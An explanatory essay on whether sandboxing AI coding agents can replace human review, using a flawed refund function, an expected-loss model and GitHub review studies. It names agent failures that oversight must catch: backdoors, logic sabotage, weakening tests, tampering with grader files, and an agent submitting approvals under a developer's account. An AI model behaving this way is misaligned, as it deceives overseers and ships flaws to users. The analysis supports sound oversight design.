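# Can containment replace human review of AI agents' work?

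## What review and containment can each catch in principle

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and calling other tools. People can check what it does at two points. In action approval, a person allows or refuses a step, such as a shell command, before the agent takes it. In output review, a person reads the finished work before anyone uses it. In software projects, that work usually arrives as a pull request, a set of code changes that someone proposes adding to the project.

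Containment instead limits what the agent can reach, whatever the agent intends. The usual method is a sandbox, a restricted space that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces around the agent's commands. Whether containment can replace review depends on which failures each of them can catch.

A sandbox works by applying rules about access. When a command inside it tries to open a file or connect to a server, the operating system allows or blocks the request based on which process made it, the type of operation (read, write or connect), and the file or host involved. If the process is allowed to write to a file, the operating system doesn't check what it writes.

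The default settings of released products let the agent change the project's own code, since it could not do its job otherwise. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, sandboxed commands in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can write to the folder they start in and everything below it, read most of the rest of the computer, and reach only internet domains that someone has approved. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a standard setting in which the agent automatically edits files and runs commands in the working folder, with the network off and no extra review for actions that stay inside the sandbox.

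Suppose a process could save either a correct or an incorrect version of a program to the same file. Both writes have the same process, operation and target, so a sandbox rule that depends only on those must allow both or block both, even if the sandbox has no bugs. Stricter settings could stop the incorrect version only by blocking the correct one too.

### A refund function with a hole in it

Take an online shop that asks an agent to add refunds, paid as store credit. A customer sends an order number, and the function has to make sure the order is theirs before it pays. The agent writes this:

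```
refund(caller, order_id):
    claim = { order: order_id, customer: caller.id }
    if not may_refund(caller, claim): reject
    order = load_order(order_id)
    add_credit(caller, order.amount)
```

The shop's existing function `may_refund` correctly compares the customer named in a claim with the customer making the request. But the agent filled in the claim with the requester's own identity, so the two always match and the check passes for everyone who has logged in. Anyone who learns another customer's order number can collect the credit for it. A correct version would load the order first and compare the requester with the owner on record.

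The agent never tried to cross the sandbox's boundary. It read the shop's order code and the permission function, both in the project folder, and wrote the new function to a file in the same folder. It then wrote and ran two tests, one in which a customer claims a refund on their own order and one in which a logged-out visitor tries to claim one. Running them started a new process inside the sandbox, which opened some project files, printed two passes and exited. The agent opened no connection, read no password and changed nothing outside the folder. A log of blocked requests would be empty, just as it would be if the agent had written the function correctly.

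Action approval, where a person allows or refuses each step, does little better here. The person sees requests to edit the refund file and run the tests, and would reasonably approve both because the task requires them. If the prompt displays the changed lines, a careful person might notice the problem, but they would then be doing output review piece by piece, before the work is complete.

*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real flaw very like this one in a popular open-source business-intelligence platform, in the function that lets users delete their access tokens (the credentials that scripts and build systems use to log in). Before deleting a token, the code used the right permission library to check the right action on the right type of object, and it stopped if the check failed. But it built the record it passed to the library from the caller's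 own details and the token identifier the caller had supplied, and used nothing from the stored token. Any logged-in user who learned the identifier of someone else's token could therefore delete it. When the researchers showed the code to a language model and asked for authorization flaws, the model reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the useless check.

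AI assistants also write bugs similar to this bug. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers working with such assistants, describes a case in which the AI wrote a profile-editing function that took the user's identity from the submitted request instead of the login session, so any user could pose as any other. One participant saw this at once by reading the code and thinking about who should be able to edit a profile.

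A machine can catch some flaws by enforcing a written rule. SQL injection, in which text from a user becomes part of a database command, is wrong in every application, so a scanner can use one rule for all of them. But each application sets its own rules for authorization, meaning who may act on what. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that returns whichever invoice the caller asks for. This is a security flaw if invoices belong to accounts, but it is correct if the company treats invoices as shared documents. Two standard code scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of the 30 published flaws of this kind in the paper's benchmark. Similarly, a person or a tool can only tell that the refund function is wrong by knowing what the shop meant by a refund.

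NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends barring agents from editing their own configuration files, even those inside the project. A shop could likewise make its permission code read-only, which would prevent an agent from weakening `may_refund`. It would not prevent this mistake, because `may_refund` is correct and the error is in how the new function calls it. The shop asked for that function, so the agent has to be allowed to write it.

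### Six failures against three safeguards

The table below extends the comparison to other kinds of failure, two of which are deliberate. A backdoor is hidden code that gives someone access or control under conditions they know, and logic sabotage is a change that makes software do the wrong thing while it appears to work. A "yes" means that the safeguard could catch the failure, because the relevant facts are available while there is still time to act. Experiments are needed to measure how often a tired person with forty changes to read will catch it.

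| Failure | Action approval | Output review | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted host files | Yes, if the person understands the command | No, the files are already gone | Yes, outside the folders the agent may write to |
| Stolen credentials | Yes, if the prompt reveals the read or the transfer | No, the finished work need not show any trace | Yes, if the credentials stay outside or every route out is closed |
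| Backdoor in delivered code | Hardly, since the step is an ordinary edit | Yes, if the reader recognizes it | No |
| Logic sabotage | Hardly, for the same reason | Yes, if the reader knows what the right result is | No |
| Honest bug | Hardly, for the same reason | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Weakened tests | Sometimes, if the prompt shows an edit to a test | Yes, if the reader also reads the tests | Only if the tests that count are out of the agent's reach |

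Containment works best against file deletion and credential theft. Both harms happen during the run, so reviewing the finished work comes too late to prevent them. Action approval can prevent them, but it relies on someone understanding a shell command under time pressure. With containment, the agent can't delete a file outside its writable folders, whether it is careless, confused or tricked. Similarly, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, Docker's sandbox product keeps credentials outside the virtual machine where the agent runs, and a proxy on the developer's machine adds them to each outgoing request.

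Sandboxes leave gaps even here. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the disk by default, so a stored key is safe only as long as the network rules stop it from being sent out. Anthropic says that file limits and network limits each depend on the other, and that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. An agent can also misuse a credential that it cannot copy. By default, Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent, a program that logs in to servers on the developer's behalf, into the sandbox. The private key stays on the host, as Docker points out, but any process in the sandbox can use that program to authenticate. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* also warns that an agent can still modify the project's code in any setup that lets it write to the project folder.

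A backdoor, logic sabotage and an honest bug differ in intent, but an agent needs the same access to produce any of them, so containment fails on all three in the same way. They differ a good deal for a human reviewer, because a competent saboteur writes code to get past review, while nobody has hidden the honest bug. Output review is the only one of these safeguards designed to catch such flaws, though it isn't necessarily good at catching them.

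Tests help, but they leave the same gap. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts 170 failures in agents' work by how the code became insecure. In 52 of them, the repair introduced a new vulnerability. In ten cases, the agent wrote a secret, such as a password or signing key, directly into the code, often within login logic that was otherwise correct. A reviewer who checks only that the feature works will easily miss this.

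Weakened tests are the exception in the table, because here containment can take over something that reviewers do. An agent that cannot make a test pass may loosen the test. In an ordinary project, the tests are in the same folder as the code and the agent has good reasons to edit them, so the sandbox allows it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training environment where agents have a root shell and can rewrite almost any file in their sandbox, including the files that the grader will look at. The designers therefore keep the reference answers on a separate server, copy in the hidden tests only at grading time, and compare the toolchain and graded inputs with a listing made at the start. An agent gains little by tampering with its own copies. A company could protect its acceptance tests in the same way. It would then know that the agent had not changed them, but if it never thought to test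 refunds on other people's orders, it would still ship the flawed function.

The people who build sandboxes already know this. NVIDIA says its guidance does not cover inaccurate or manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), a study of agents that act by writing code, says that isolation alone does not prevent attacks that stay within what the sandbox permits. Research on untrusted models, which might be working against their users, treats limiting a model's access and inspecting its output as separate safeguards. Similarly, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) puts scanning agent-written code and confining its execution in different categories.

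### How the work gets out

An agent whose work never left the sandbox would be very safe but useless, so sandbox designs include a way for work to leave. Products handle this in different ways.

In the most common arrangement, the agent and the developer share a folder, so the agent's edits appear on the developer's machine as soon as the agent saves them. Changes to project files are the first item in Docker's list of what crosses the boundary back to the host. Docker also offers a mode in which the agent works on a private copy of the repository inside the virtual machine, and its edits reach the developer's machine only when the developer fetches them. This is an improvement because it gives somebody a chance to review the edits, but a person still has to do the review.

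A software project contains many files that run as a side effect of ordinary work, even when the developer hasn't chosen to run the program. Zed makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Its *Sandboxing* warns that an agent can write code into the files that control how a project builds, and that this code then runs outside the sandbox, with the developer's own access, the next time the developer builds the project. Some editor tools also execute parts of a project to analyse it, so code can run without the developer starting a build. Zed's sandbox covers the agent's terminal commands and web requests, but not the developer's own terminal, the editor's language tools or, according to Zed's announcement of the feature, the agent's own file-editing tool.

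Zed blocks some of these routes. For example, its sandboxed commands cannot write to the project's version-control data, and users cannot grant an exception. But the company does not claim to block them all. It writes that a sandbox is "not a substitute for good security practices", and one of the practices it recommends is reviewing changes before committing them. Docker similarly advises developers to treat files that come out of a sandbox like a pull request from a contributor they don't trust. It adds that some of the files that run automatically do not appear in the usual display of changes, so developers have to check them separately.

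The makers of these products therefore tell their customers to read the work that comes out of the containment. *SideKernel* (2026), a sandbox design for Apple computers, shows why. It treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, and its stated goal towards the host is to protect the running system and the files that the user has *not* shared with the agent. The user has shared the project, so this goal doesn't cover it.

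### An expected-loss model

Whether a company with a sandbox and no reviewers is badly off depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into these two factors. Multiplying them gives an expected loss, and a simple example with invented numbers is enough to show how the safeguards combine.

An agent carries out 1,000 tasks. In five of them, the run itself does harm, for example by deleting files. Each of these runs does 100 units of harm without a sandbox and 5 units inside one. In another five, the run does no harm but the output is flawed, and each flawed output does 100 units of harm once it is used. Output review catches 40% of the flawed outputs, or two out of five on average. It can't prevent the harm done during runs, because that happens before anyone reads the output.

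With no safeguards, the loss is 500 + 500 = 1,000. Review alone reduces the second part to 300, for a total of 800. Containment alone reduces the first part to 25, for a total of 525. With both, the loss is 25 + 300 = 325. The right-hand column shows the same calculations for an agent that does harm in only one run out of 1,000.

| Safeguards | Loss with five harmful runs | Loss with one harmful run |
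|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 600 |
| Output review alone | 800 | 400 |
| Containment alone | 525 | 505 |
| Both | 325 | 305 |

A company that could have only one safeguard should choose the sandbox if it has five harmful runs per 1,000 tasks, but the reviewer if it has one. Containment saves 95 units per harmful run and review saves 200 units in total, so they save the same amount at about 2.1 harmful runs per 1,000 tasks. Review becomes the stronger choice as agents behave better, provided that their output doesn't improve just as fast. Giving agents more access strengthens the case for containment, because each accident does more damage.

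The differences between the rows matter more for the question of replacement than the totals do. Adding review saves 200 units without a sandbox (1,000 down to 800) and the same 200 with one (525 down to 325), so the sandbox has taken over none of what review saves. A company that installs a sandbox and stops reviewing lowers its losses from 800 to 525 and is better off, but it now lets through every flaw that its reviewers used to catch.

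The analysis so far has left out the cost of reading. In this model, reading is worth dropping if it costs more than 0.2 units per task. That threshold is the same with or without a sandbox, so adding a sandbox is not a reason to stop reading.

The result is quite different for action approval. Suppose a person approving each step catches 40% of the harmful runs. This saves 200 units without a sandbox but only 10 with one, because the sandbox would have limited the harm from those runs anyway. Here containment replaces nearly all of the human attention. Much of the confusion about whether sandboxes replace review seems to come from using one word for both activities.

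The model overstates the benefit of containment in one respect, because it assumes that contained harm stays contained. If one of the five harmful runs instead leaves something in the project that later executes on the developer's machine, it causes the full 100 units of loss unless a reviewer catches it (again with a 40% chance). The expected loss is then 620 units with containment alone and 382 with both containment and review. Review therefore becomes slightly more valuable, preventing 238 units of loss instead of 200.

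### Containing the software after release

A defender of containment can answer that operators should contain the finished software as well as the agent that wrote it. They can grant the software only the access its job requires (least privilege), release it to a few users before everyone else (staged rollout), and keep the previous version ready to restore (rollback). On this view, if flaws in running software do little harm, nobody needs to find them before release.

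Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, has built something close to this. Its staff ask an agent for small applications, and the platform runs them without anyone having to inspect the code first. Jones and Carter explain in *Cloudflare OS* that every agent and application starts with no access to anything, and that the server code runs with outbound network connections switched off. When an application needs an outside service, it goes through a component called a Gatekeeper, which holds the credential and enforces a policy. The policy might cover a single code repository, let the application read the repository's bug reports but not its source code, hide certain fields, limit the rate of requests, and require a person's approval before anything merges.

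Kenton Varda, the platform's lead architect, presented a prototype in *Gadgets* (2026) in which each document is its own copy of an application in its own sandbox. A slide editor holds exactly one set of slides, so the platform can decide who may open them without relying on the AI-written code. Varda claims that security bugs in such code do not matter, since they cannot leak data out of the sandbox. The published write-up of the talk makes the narrower claim that a bug need not give anyone authority beyond the application's boundary, as long as the isolation and the grants hold. InfoQ's *Cloudflare OS* (2026) similarly notes, in an editor's note, that a Gatekeeper with badly configured grants remains a risk.

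The narrower claim is still strong, and it applies to the refund function. If the shop ran a separate copy of its refund code for each customer, with access to only that customer's orders, the faulty check would still approve everything, but it could no longer approve a refund on someone else's order. Somebody has to write the rule that ties each copy to one customer, and somebody should read it. But one short rule serves every application on the platform, and reading it once takes far less work than reading the code for every application.

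Most shops instead use one service to handle everybody's refunds, so it needs authority over every order and the power to issue credit. Least privilege then keeps the refund code away from payroll and customers' addresses, and a daily limit caps how much it can pay out. Below the cap, the flawed function still gives credit to the wrong people, using the same powers it needs to credit the right ones. Even in the separate-copies design, it could pay the wrong amount, pay twice, or honour a claim long after the deadline. A policy could forbid each of these errors, but it would then be a second description of what a refund is and would need as much checking as the code did.

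Staged rollout has a different weakness, because it works only if someone notices the problem. Teams commonly use feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on for selected users without a new release. Cloudflare's *Introducing Flagship* (2026) describes a flag service designed with AI-written code in mind. If the refund code crashes for the first 1% of customers, the error count jumps and an engineer turns the switch off. But if it pays the wrong people, every request succeeds, so the error count doesn't rise. In the token-deletion flaw that Yang and colleagues found, the server answered the improper request with the ordinary success code and logged it as a generic event. A flaw like that can pass through every stage of a rollout without showing up as an error.

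Rolling back code doesn't undo what the code has already done. It can't recover credit that customers have spent or make exposed information secret again. Duarte and colleagues recount that after an access-control flaw exposed reviewers' identities on OpenReview, a platform for scientific peer review, the organizers could restore the scores but not the reviewers' anonymity.

So containing deployed software bounds crashes, runaway use of resources, and any access the program doesn't need. It does not bound wrong results within the authority the program must have. The benefit therefore depends on how many of the flawed outputs are of the kind that containment bounds. In the invented example with five harmful runs, if three of the five flawed outputs are of that kind, each of those three causes a loss of 5 units instead of 100. With the agent and its software both contained and no reviewer,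 the total loss is 25 + 15 + 200 = 240, compared with 325 for a sandboxed agent with a reviewer. Adding the reviewer back would reduce the loss by another 86 units, less than half of the 200-unit reduction that review provided before.

This is the only place in the model where containment takes over part of what output review did, and it does so by reducing the harm flaws do, without finding any. A team with that mix of flaws has a decent argument for reviewing less code, and for focusing the review it still does on code that moves money or controls who can see what, because the remaining loss comes from flaws there.

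### Work that never runs

Much of what agents produce is not deployed software. Jones and Carter list documents, slides and spreadsheets among the things that Cloudflare's employees make with their platform every day. A sales forecast takes effect when somebody believes it. It has no privileges to reduce, and restoring a previous version would not undo a decision already based on it.

The agent may well have written and run code to make the forecast, inside an excellent sandbox. *MuninAI* (2026), a system that research groups can host themselves, runs generated code in a sandbox and labels each result to show whether the code has been executed, compiled or only checked for style. The label is useful because users otherwise can't tell whether the code has run. But its designers concede that running a program shows only that it runs, and they mention a plotting script that picks the wrong column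 of data and still passes the style check.

Containment can help control who sees an agent's work. Cloudflare's platform records which sources an agent has read and checks that anyone who opens the resulting work has permission to see those sources. This makes a confidential figure less likely to reach the wrong person, but an authorized reader still has to check the figure against the data to find out whether it is wrong.

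## How much agent-written code people still read

In the expected-loss model, output review saves 200 units if people read all 1,000 outputs. If they read only three in ten, picked without regard to risk, it saves 60. A company that reads so few has already lost most of the benefit of review, whether or not it has a sandbox.

Researchers can't watch developers read code in thousands of projects, so they count the review activity recorded on GitHub, the largest site for hosting and developing software. A reviewer there can comment on a pull request, leave an inline comment on a particular line, request changes or approve.

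People who say that review is declining may mean that fewer changes get a human reviewer, that reviewers look less closely at each change, or that reviewers can't keep up with the volume. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal, though commentators often treat them as one.

### The share of changes with a human reviewer

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. The pull requests come from AIDev, a public dataset that several other studies also use. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review. Among the 12,975 that did, 58.8% had only AI reviewers, 10.1% had only human reviewers and 31.1% had both. Only 15.9% of all the pull requests had a recorded review by a person.

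These figures are only weak evidence that people have stopped reviewing, because they don't include a comparison with code that people wrote. Duma and colleagues compared the two in repositories where they had pull requests from both agents and people. The table gives the results as shares of all pull requests, calculated from their counts.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
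| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In these repositories, an agent's change was about as likely as a person's to get a human reviewer, and slightly more likely to get a review of some kind. The 61.4% comes mostly from the other repositories, where 74% of the 23,980 agent pull requests had no recorded review. Duma and colleagues had no usable human-written pull requests from those repositories, so we can't tell from their data whether developers there treat each other's code differently. They also included changes that were never merged, and an abandoned change does little harm if nobody reviews it.

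In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked review coverage over time, counting only merged changes. They sampled 3,000 repositories that contained work by both agents and people, and retrieved the full history of 2,860 of them up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, only about 12% had none, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for people's pull requests. The share of repositories that merged every agent pull request without review also fell, from 34% in May 2025 to 13%. The AIDev data stop in July 2025, so the figures from Duma and colleagues describe the period around the start of this decline.

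Developers also seem to choose which changes to review. In projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' test changes were merged unreviewed, compared with 41% of their refactorings (which reorganize code without altering what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that projects decide what to review by how risky a change seems. That is sensible for most tests, but it means that tests weakened by an agent also go unread.

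### Does the developer who asked for the code count as a reviewer?

Agarwal and colleagues show that whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's code depends on whether the agent is counted as an author or a tool. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a change, reads the result, comments on it and merges it. The developer is an independent reviewer if the agent is the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is a tool, like a text editor.

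They sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the review and averaged each group's share across projects. The averages cover the whole period and weight every project equally, so the top row is well above the 12% for February 2026.

| Humans who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
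| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, the last three rows are all independent review of its work, and they total 65.5%. For people's pull requests, only the last two rows count, and they total 48.0%. If the agent counts as a tool, the second row no longer counts, so the total for the same agent pull requests falls to 25.4%, while the figure for people's stays at 48.0%.

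Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. Which one is more useful depends on the flaw. A developer who asked for a refund function did not write the faulty check and knows what a refund is supposed to be, so they can act as an independent reviewer for that mistake. They are much less help if they asked for the wrong thing, and no help if they are trying to hide something in the code. Companies require a second person partly to guard against those cases, and an agent working for the first person doesn't fill that role.

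The dominance of the second row also helps explain a result in *On Autopilot?* (2026), which separates pull requests made by AI alone from those made by a person and an AI together. Of the joint pull requests that were merged, 79.0% received no outside review or comment. AI-only pull requests drew more comments and reviews, and only 1.3% of them closed without any from the project's contributors. Other contributors may well assume that the developer who worked with the AI has already checked the result.

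This also limits what we can conclude from the fall to 12%, since a pull request leaves the "no human review" group as soon as the developer who invoked the agent joins the discussion. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from more agent changes getting some review, and that the number of people joining each review grew only modestly.

### What GitHub's records miss

A maintainer can read every line of a pull request, find nothing wrong and merge it without leaving a comment on GitHub. Duma and colleagues acknowledge this, and count such pull requests as unreviewed because they can't tell them apart from the ones nobody opened.

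Agents make this problem worse because developers now do a lot of their reading before a pull request exists. A developer may read the changes in an editor or a chat window, ask the agent for fixes, and only then submit the result. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes Delta, a tool that keeps the whole process inside the conversation with the agent. Zed, the editor company, built Delta and turned off pull requests for Delta's own code. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had committed 570 changes there. None of those changes has a pull request, so a study of pull requests would miss them all, however carefully the team had read them. Treude and Baltes point out that measured rates of unreviewed merging could rise even if developers reviewed every change.

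An approval doesn't prove that somebody read the code, either. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes an example from Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. Manji, the technical lead, was directing many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account. The company required every change to the main branch to have an approval from an account other than the author's. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into that branch, excluding automated dependency updates, met this requirement.

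But 71 of the 263, or 27%, had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub shows each of these as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. Manji had made some of the decisions and the agent passed them on, while he had left others to the agent. Nobody recorded which were which, so even Manji can't reconstruct it. Manji also notes that GitHub Copilot's AI reviewer can now submit approvals that count toward the number a repository requires.

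The repository studies may also count some agents' work as human review. Duma and colleagues removed automated accounts by looking for bot-like usernames, which would not catch an agent working under a developer's ordinary login. Bashi AI has three engineers, and no study has measured how common the practice is elsewhere. Review records can therefore overstate or understate how much agent-written code people read, and there is no good estimate of either error.

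### How closely reviewers look

Two pull requests can each have a human reviewer and still get very different amounts of attention. In their same-repository comparison, Duma and colleagues also sorted people's comments by purpose, which gives a rough measure of that attention. They classed every comment as human review unless it was an instruction to an AI agent ("fix the lint failure") or a command to an automated build system, so the category includes a bare "thanks" as well as detailed criticism.

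Dividing their comment counts by the number of pull requests with a human reviewer gives about 1.4 such comments on an agent's change and 2.4 on a person's. The agent figure leaves out instructions to the agent, and a reviewer who spots a bug in an agent's work will often just tell the agent to fix it. Including instructions brings the figures to 2.0 and 2.4. The remaining gap may not mean that reviewers scrutinize agents' code less, because Duma and colleagues did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

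However, the survey paper *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. More rounds mean more work for the reviewer, but they could also mean that the code was worse or took several attempts to get right.

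Snapshots like these can't show whether a given person becomes less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows individual reviewers. It compares early and late reviews by each of the 400 people in AIDev who had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Those 400 people did 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025.

The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and inline comments fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. These figures pool all the reviews, so the busiest reviewers influence them most, and they compare only the earliest and latest reviews. Giving each reviewer equal weight and comparing the first half of their reviews with the second half shows a smaller rise in approval, from 30.5% to 36.6%. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell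 for 28%.

### Habituation, earned trust or workload

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation for the rise in approvals, meaning that reviewers who have approved a run of good changes start to expect the next one to be good and stop checking carefully. Approvals could also have risen because the code was good enough to justify reviewers' trust, or because reviewers with a growing queue approved changes to clear it.

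Approval of agents' work rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, and some simpler explanations for the rise don't fit the data. The typical size of agents' pull requests did not shrink over the period, so later changes were not obviously easier. Reviewers did not become more lenient in general either. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories, and approval of those fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

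Separating habituation from earned trust is much harder. Yu and colleagues' main argument is that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more often but inspect just as closely. Instead, the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (rank correlation of −0.56).

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of comments depends on how many faults a reviewer finds as well as how much effort they put in. If an agent's code has fewer faults, someone who reads it as carefully as before will approve more and comment less, so the same correlation would appear if reviewers' trust were earned.

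Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time. If agents had simply improved for everybody, approval should depend on the date. They fitted a model for each reviewer and found that approval depended on how many reviews the person had done, and that the date added little. This is some evidence against a general improvement in the code. But the typical reviewer had done only about 17 reviews, and each person's count rises with the date, so the models had little data for separating the two effects. Reviewers could also have learned from experience which kinds of agent change are safe, and that would be earned trust as well.

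Independent evidence suggests that some trust was warranted. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares the work of five agents with a matched set of human pull requests from about the same months. Developers reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people. Across all five agents, the code was also less likely to contain patterns that suggest a security weakness, such as a password written directly into a file. But neither measure would detect an unnoticed flaw like the one in the refund function.

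The evidence on individual agents is mixed. In Yu and colleagues' data, reviewers' early approval rate was higher for Codex (35.5%) than for GitHub Copilot (28.1%), which fits the idea that they were responding to quality. But their approval rate then rose most for Copilot, whose work drew the most change requests in *Not All Agents Are Equal*.

The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' early periods to 13.5 hours in their late ones. GitHub doesn't record when a person starts reading, so these times include waiting, which probably accounts for most of the increase and suggests longer queues. However, Yu and colleagues found almost no relationship between how long a review took to arrive and whether it was an approval, which weakens the theory that people were approving changes to clear a backlog.

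Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested the habituation explanation on the same reviewers in a September 2026 follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*. They reasoned that if reviewers were paying less attention, their comments should become poorer too. They measured vocabulary variety, information per word, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they asked for something concrete. None of these measures declined as reviewers gained experience. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last.

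Together with the earlier study, this means that reviewers left fewer comments, but the comments were as long and specific as before. That counts against the most obvious form of habituation, in which reviewers drift toward empty remarks. It doesn't rule out a less obvious one, because a person who skips half the files can still write good comments on the other half.

The follow-up also confirms that approval rose, but it is more modest about the effect, calling it small and noting that its importance depends on how many defects got through, which neither study measured. It reports no clear direction in approval of human-written code, where the first study reported a decline. Both studies use reviews from the first seven months of 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. Approval rates alone can't settle the matter, because nobody knows how many flaws the code contained. Experiments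 can avoid this problem by planting a known number of flaws.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

Public repositories are a poor guide to companies, which write much of the world's software. The best-known company figures come from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026*. Faros, which sells software that tracks the work of engineering teams, used two years of data on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, it compared the two quarters when AI tool use was lowest with the two when it was highest.

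Faros reports a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without review by either a person or an AI. This is a relative increase, and Faros gives no starting level, so the figure doesn't show what share of merges now have no review. That share could have risen from 10% to about 13%, or from 40% to about 53%.

It is also unclear whether the 31.3% increase is in the share of pull requests merged without review or in their number. Merges per developer rose 16.2% over the same comparison. If the number of unreviewed merges grew 31.3% and team sizes stayed about the same, the share grew by only about 13%.

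Comments per pull request rose by 25%, which Faros interprets as a sign that the code needs more scrutiny. But the average pull request grew by 51.3%, so comments per changed line fell by roughly 17%. Some of the comments came from AI reviewers, which reviewed 25% of pull requests, up from none in Faros's previous dataset. People's comments per line therefore probably fell by more. Bugs per pull request rose by 28.7%, so the decline is hard to explain by cleaner code.

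The median wait for a first review rose 156.6%, and the median time in review rose 441.5%. Agents opened fewer than 1% of these pull requests on their own, so the figures mostly describe people submitting code they wrote with AI help. Companies that let agents submit work directly could have even more code to review.

LeadDev, which publishes and runs conferences for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the survey (Kerner 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, VentureBeat). Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45% of respondents, and 38% said review had slowed since they adopted AI, while 25% said it had sped up. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and had a commercial interest in these findings.

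In the same survey, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, a less convenient result for a seller of AI review. This is far more human review than Duma and colleagues found on GitHub. Both findings could be right, because developers who read an agent's changes before submitting them may well call that manual review, and GitHub would have no record of it. Respondents may also have described their company's policy more than its practice.

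Kerner reports that 58% of respondents said that when reading agent-written code, they understand its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system.

That is a serious limitation for flaws like the one in the refund function, which a reviewer can see only with both the details and the context. The two engineers at Bashi AI similarly told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the changed lines.

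An earlier LeadDev survey suggests that requiring full review increases the time people spend reviewing. LeadDev found that 57% of organizations required a person to review all AI-generated code. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) reports that 38% of respondents still working under such a rule were spending more time on review than before. Of all respondents, 29% said that reviews take longer with AI.

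Much of the evidence on review capacity comes from companies with something to sell. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about the future of pull requests and found that 35 described overstretched reviewers, but vendors had written 22 of the 50. As a check on these accounts, Agarwal and colleagues' GitHub data show that the median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026. Some of that increase must come from people starting to review changes they used to merge without review. But the median for people's own pull requests also rose, from about five hours to about eight, while the share with no review stayed the same, which suggests that pull requests were waiting longer for reviewers.

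Reviewers who can't read everything have to choose what to review. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about when they would spend effort on an AI-written pull request. Few rejected such work outright. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change that made sense for the project, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after merging. These conditions are reasonable, but an honest and well-presented pull request can meet all of them and still contain the refund bug.

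### Which claims of decline hold up

The claim about capacity has the best support. Vendors exaggerate it, but waiting times rose in both Faros's company data and public repositories, and reviewers complain about the load.

In public GitHub projects, the share of agents' changes with a recorded human review rose steeply between mid-2025 and early 2026, although much of the added review came from the developer who had asked for the code. The claim that people review a shrinking share is therefore mostly wrong for these projects. In companies, unreviewed merging seems to have increased, but nobody has published the rate it started from.

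Reviews are probably somewhat less thorough than they used to be. The rise in approvals is real but small, and can be explained without assuming that reviewers are less careful. The drop in comments per line in Faros's data is harder to explain that way, because bugs increased at the same time. The LeadDev respondents also admit to reading code in a way that would miss many logic errors. None of this evidence shows how many flaws reviewers now miss that they would once have caught.

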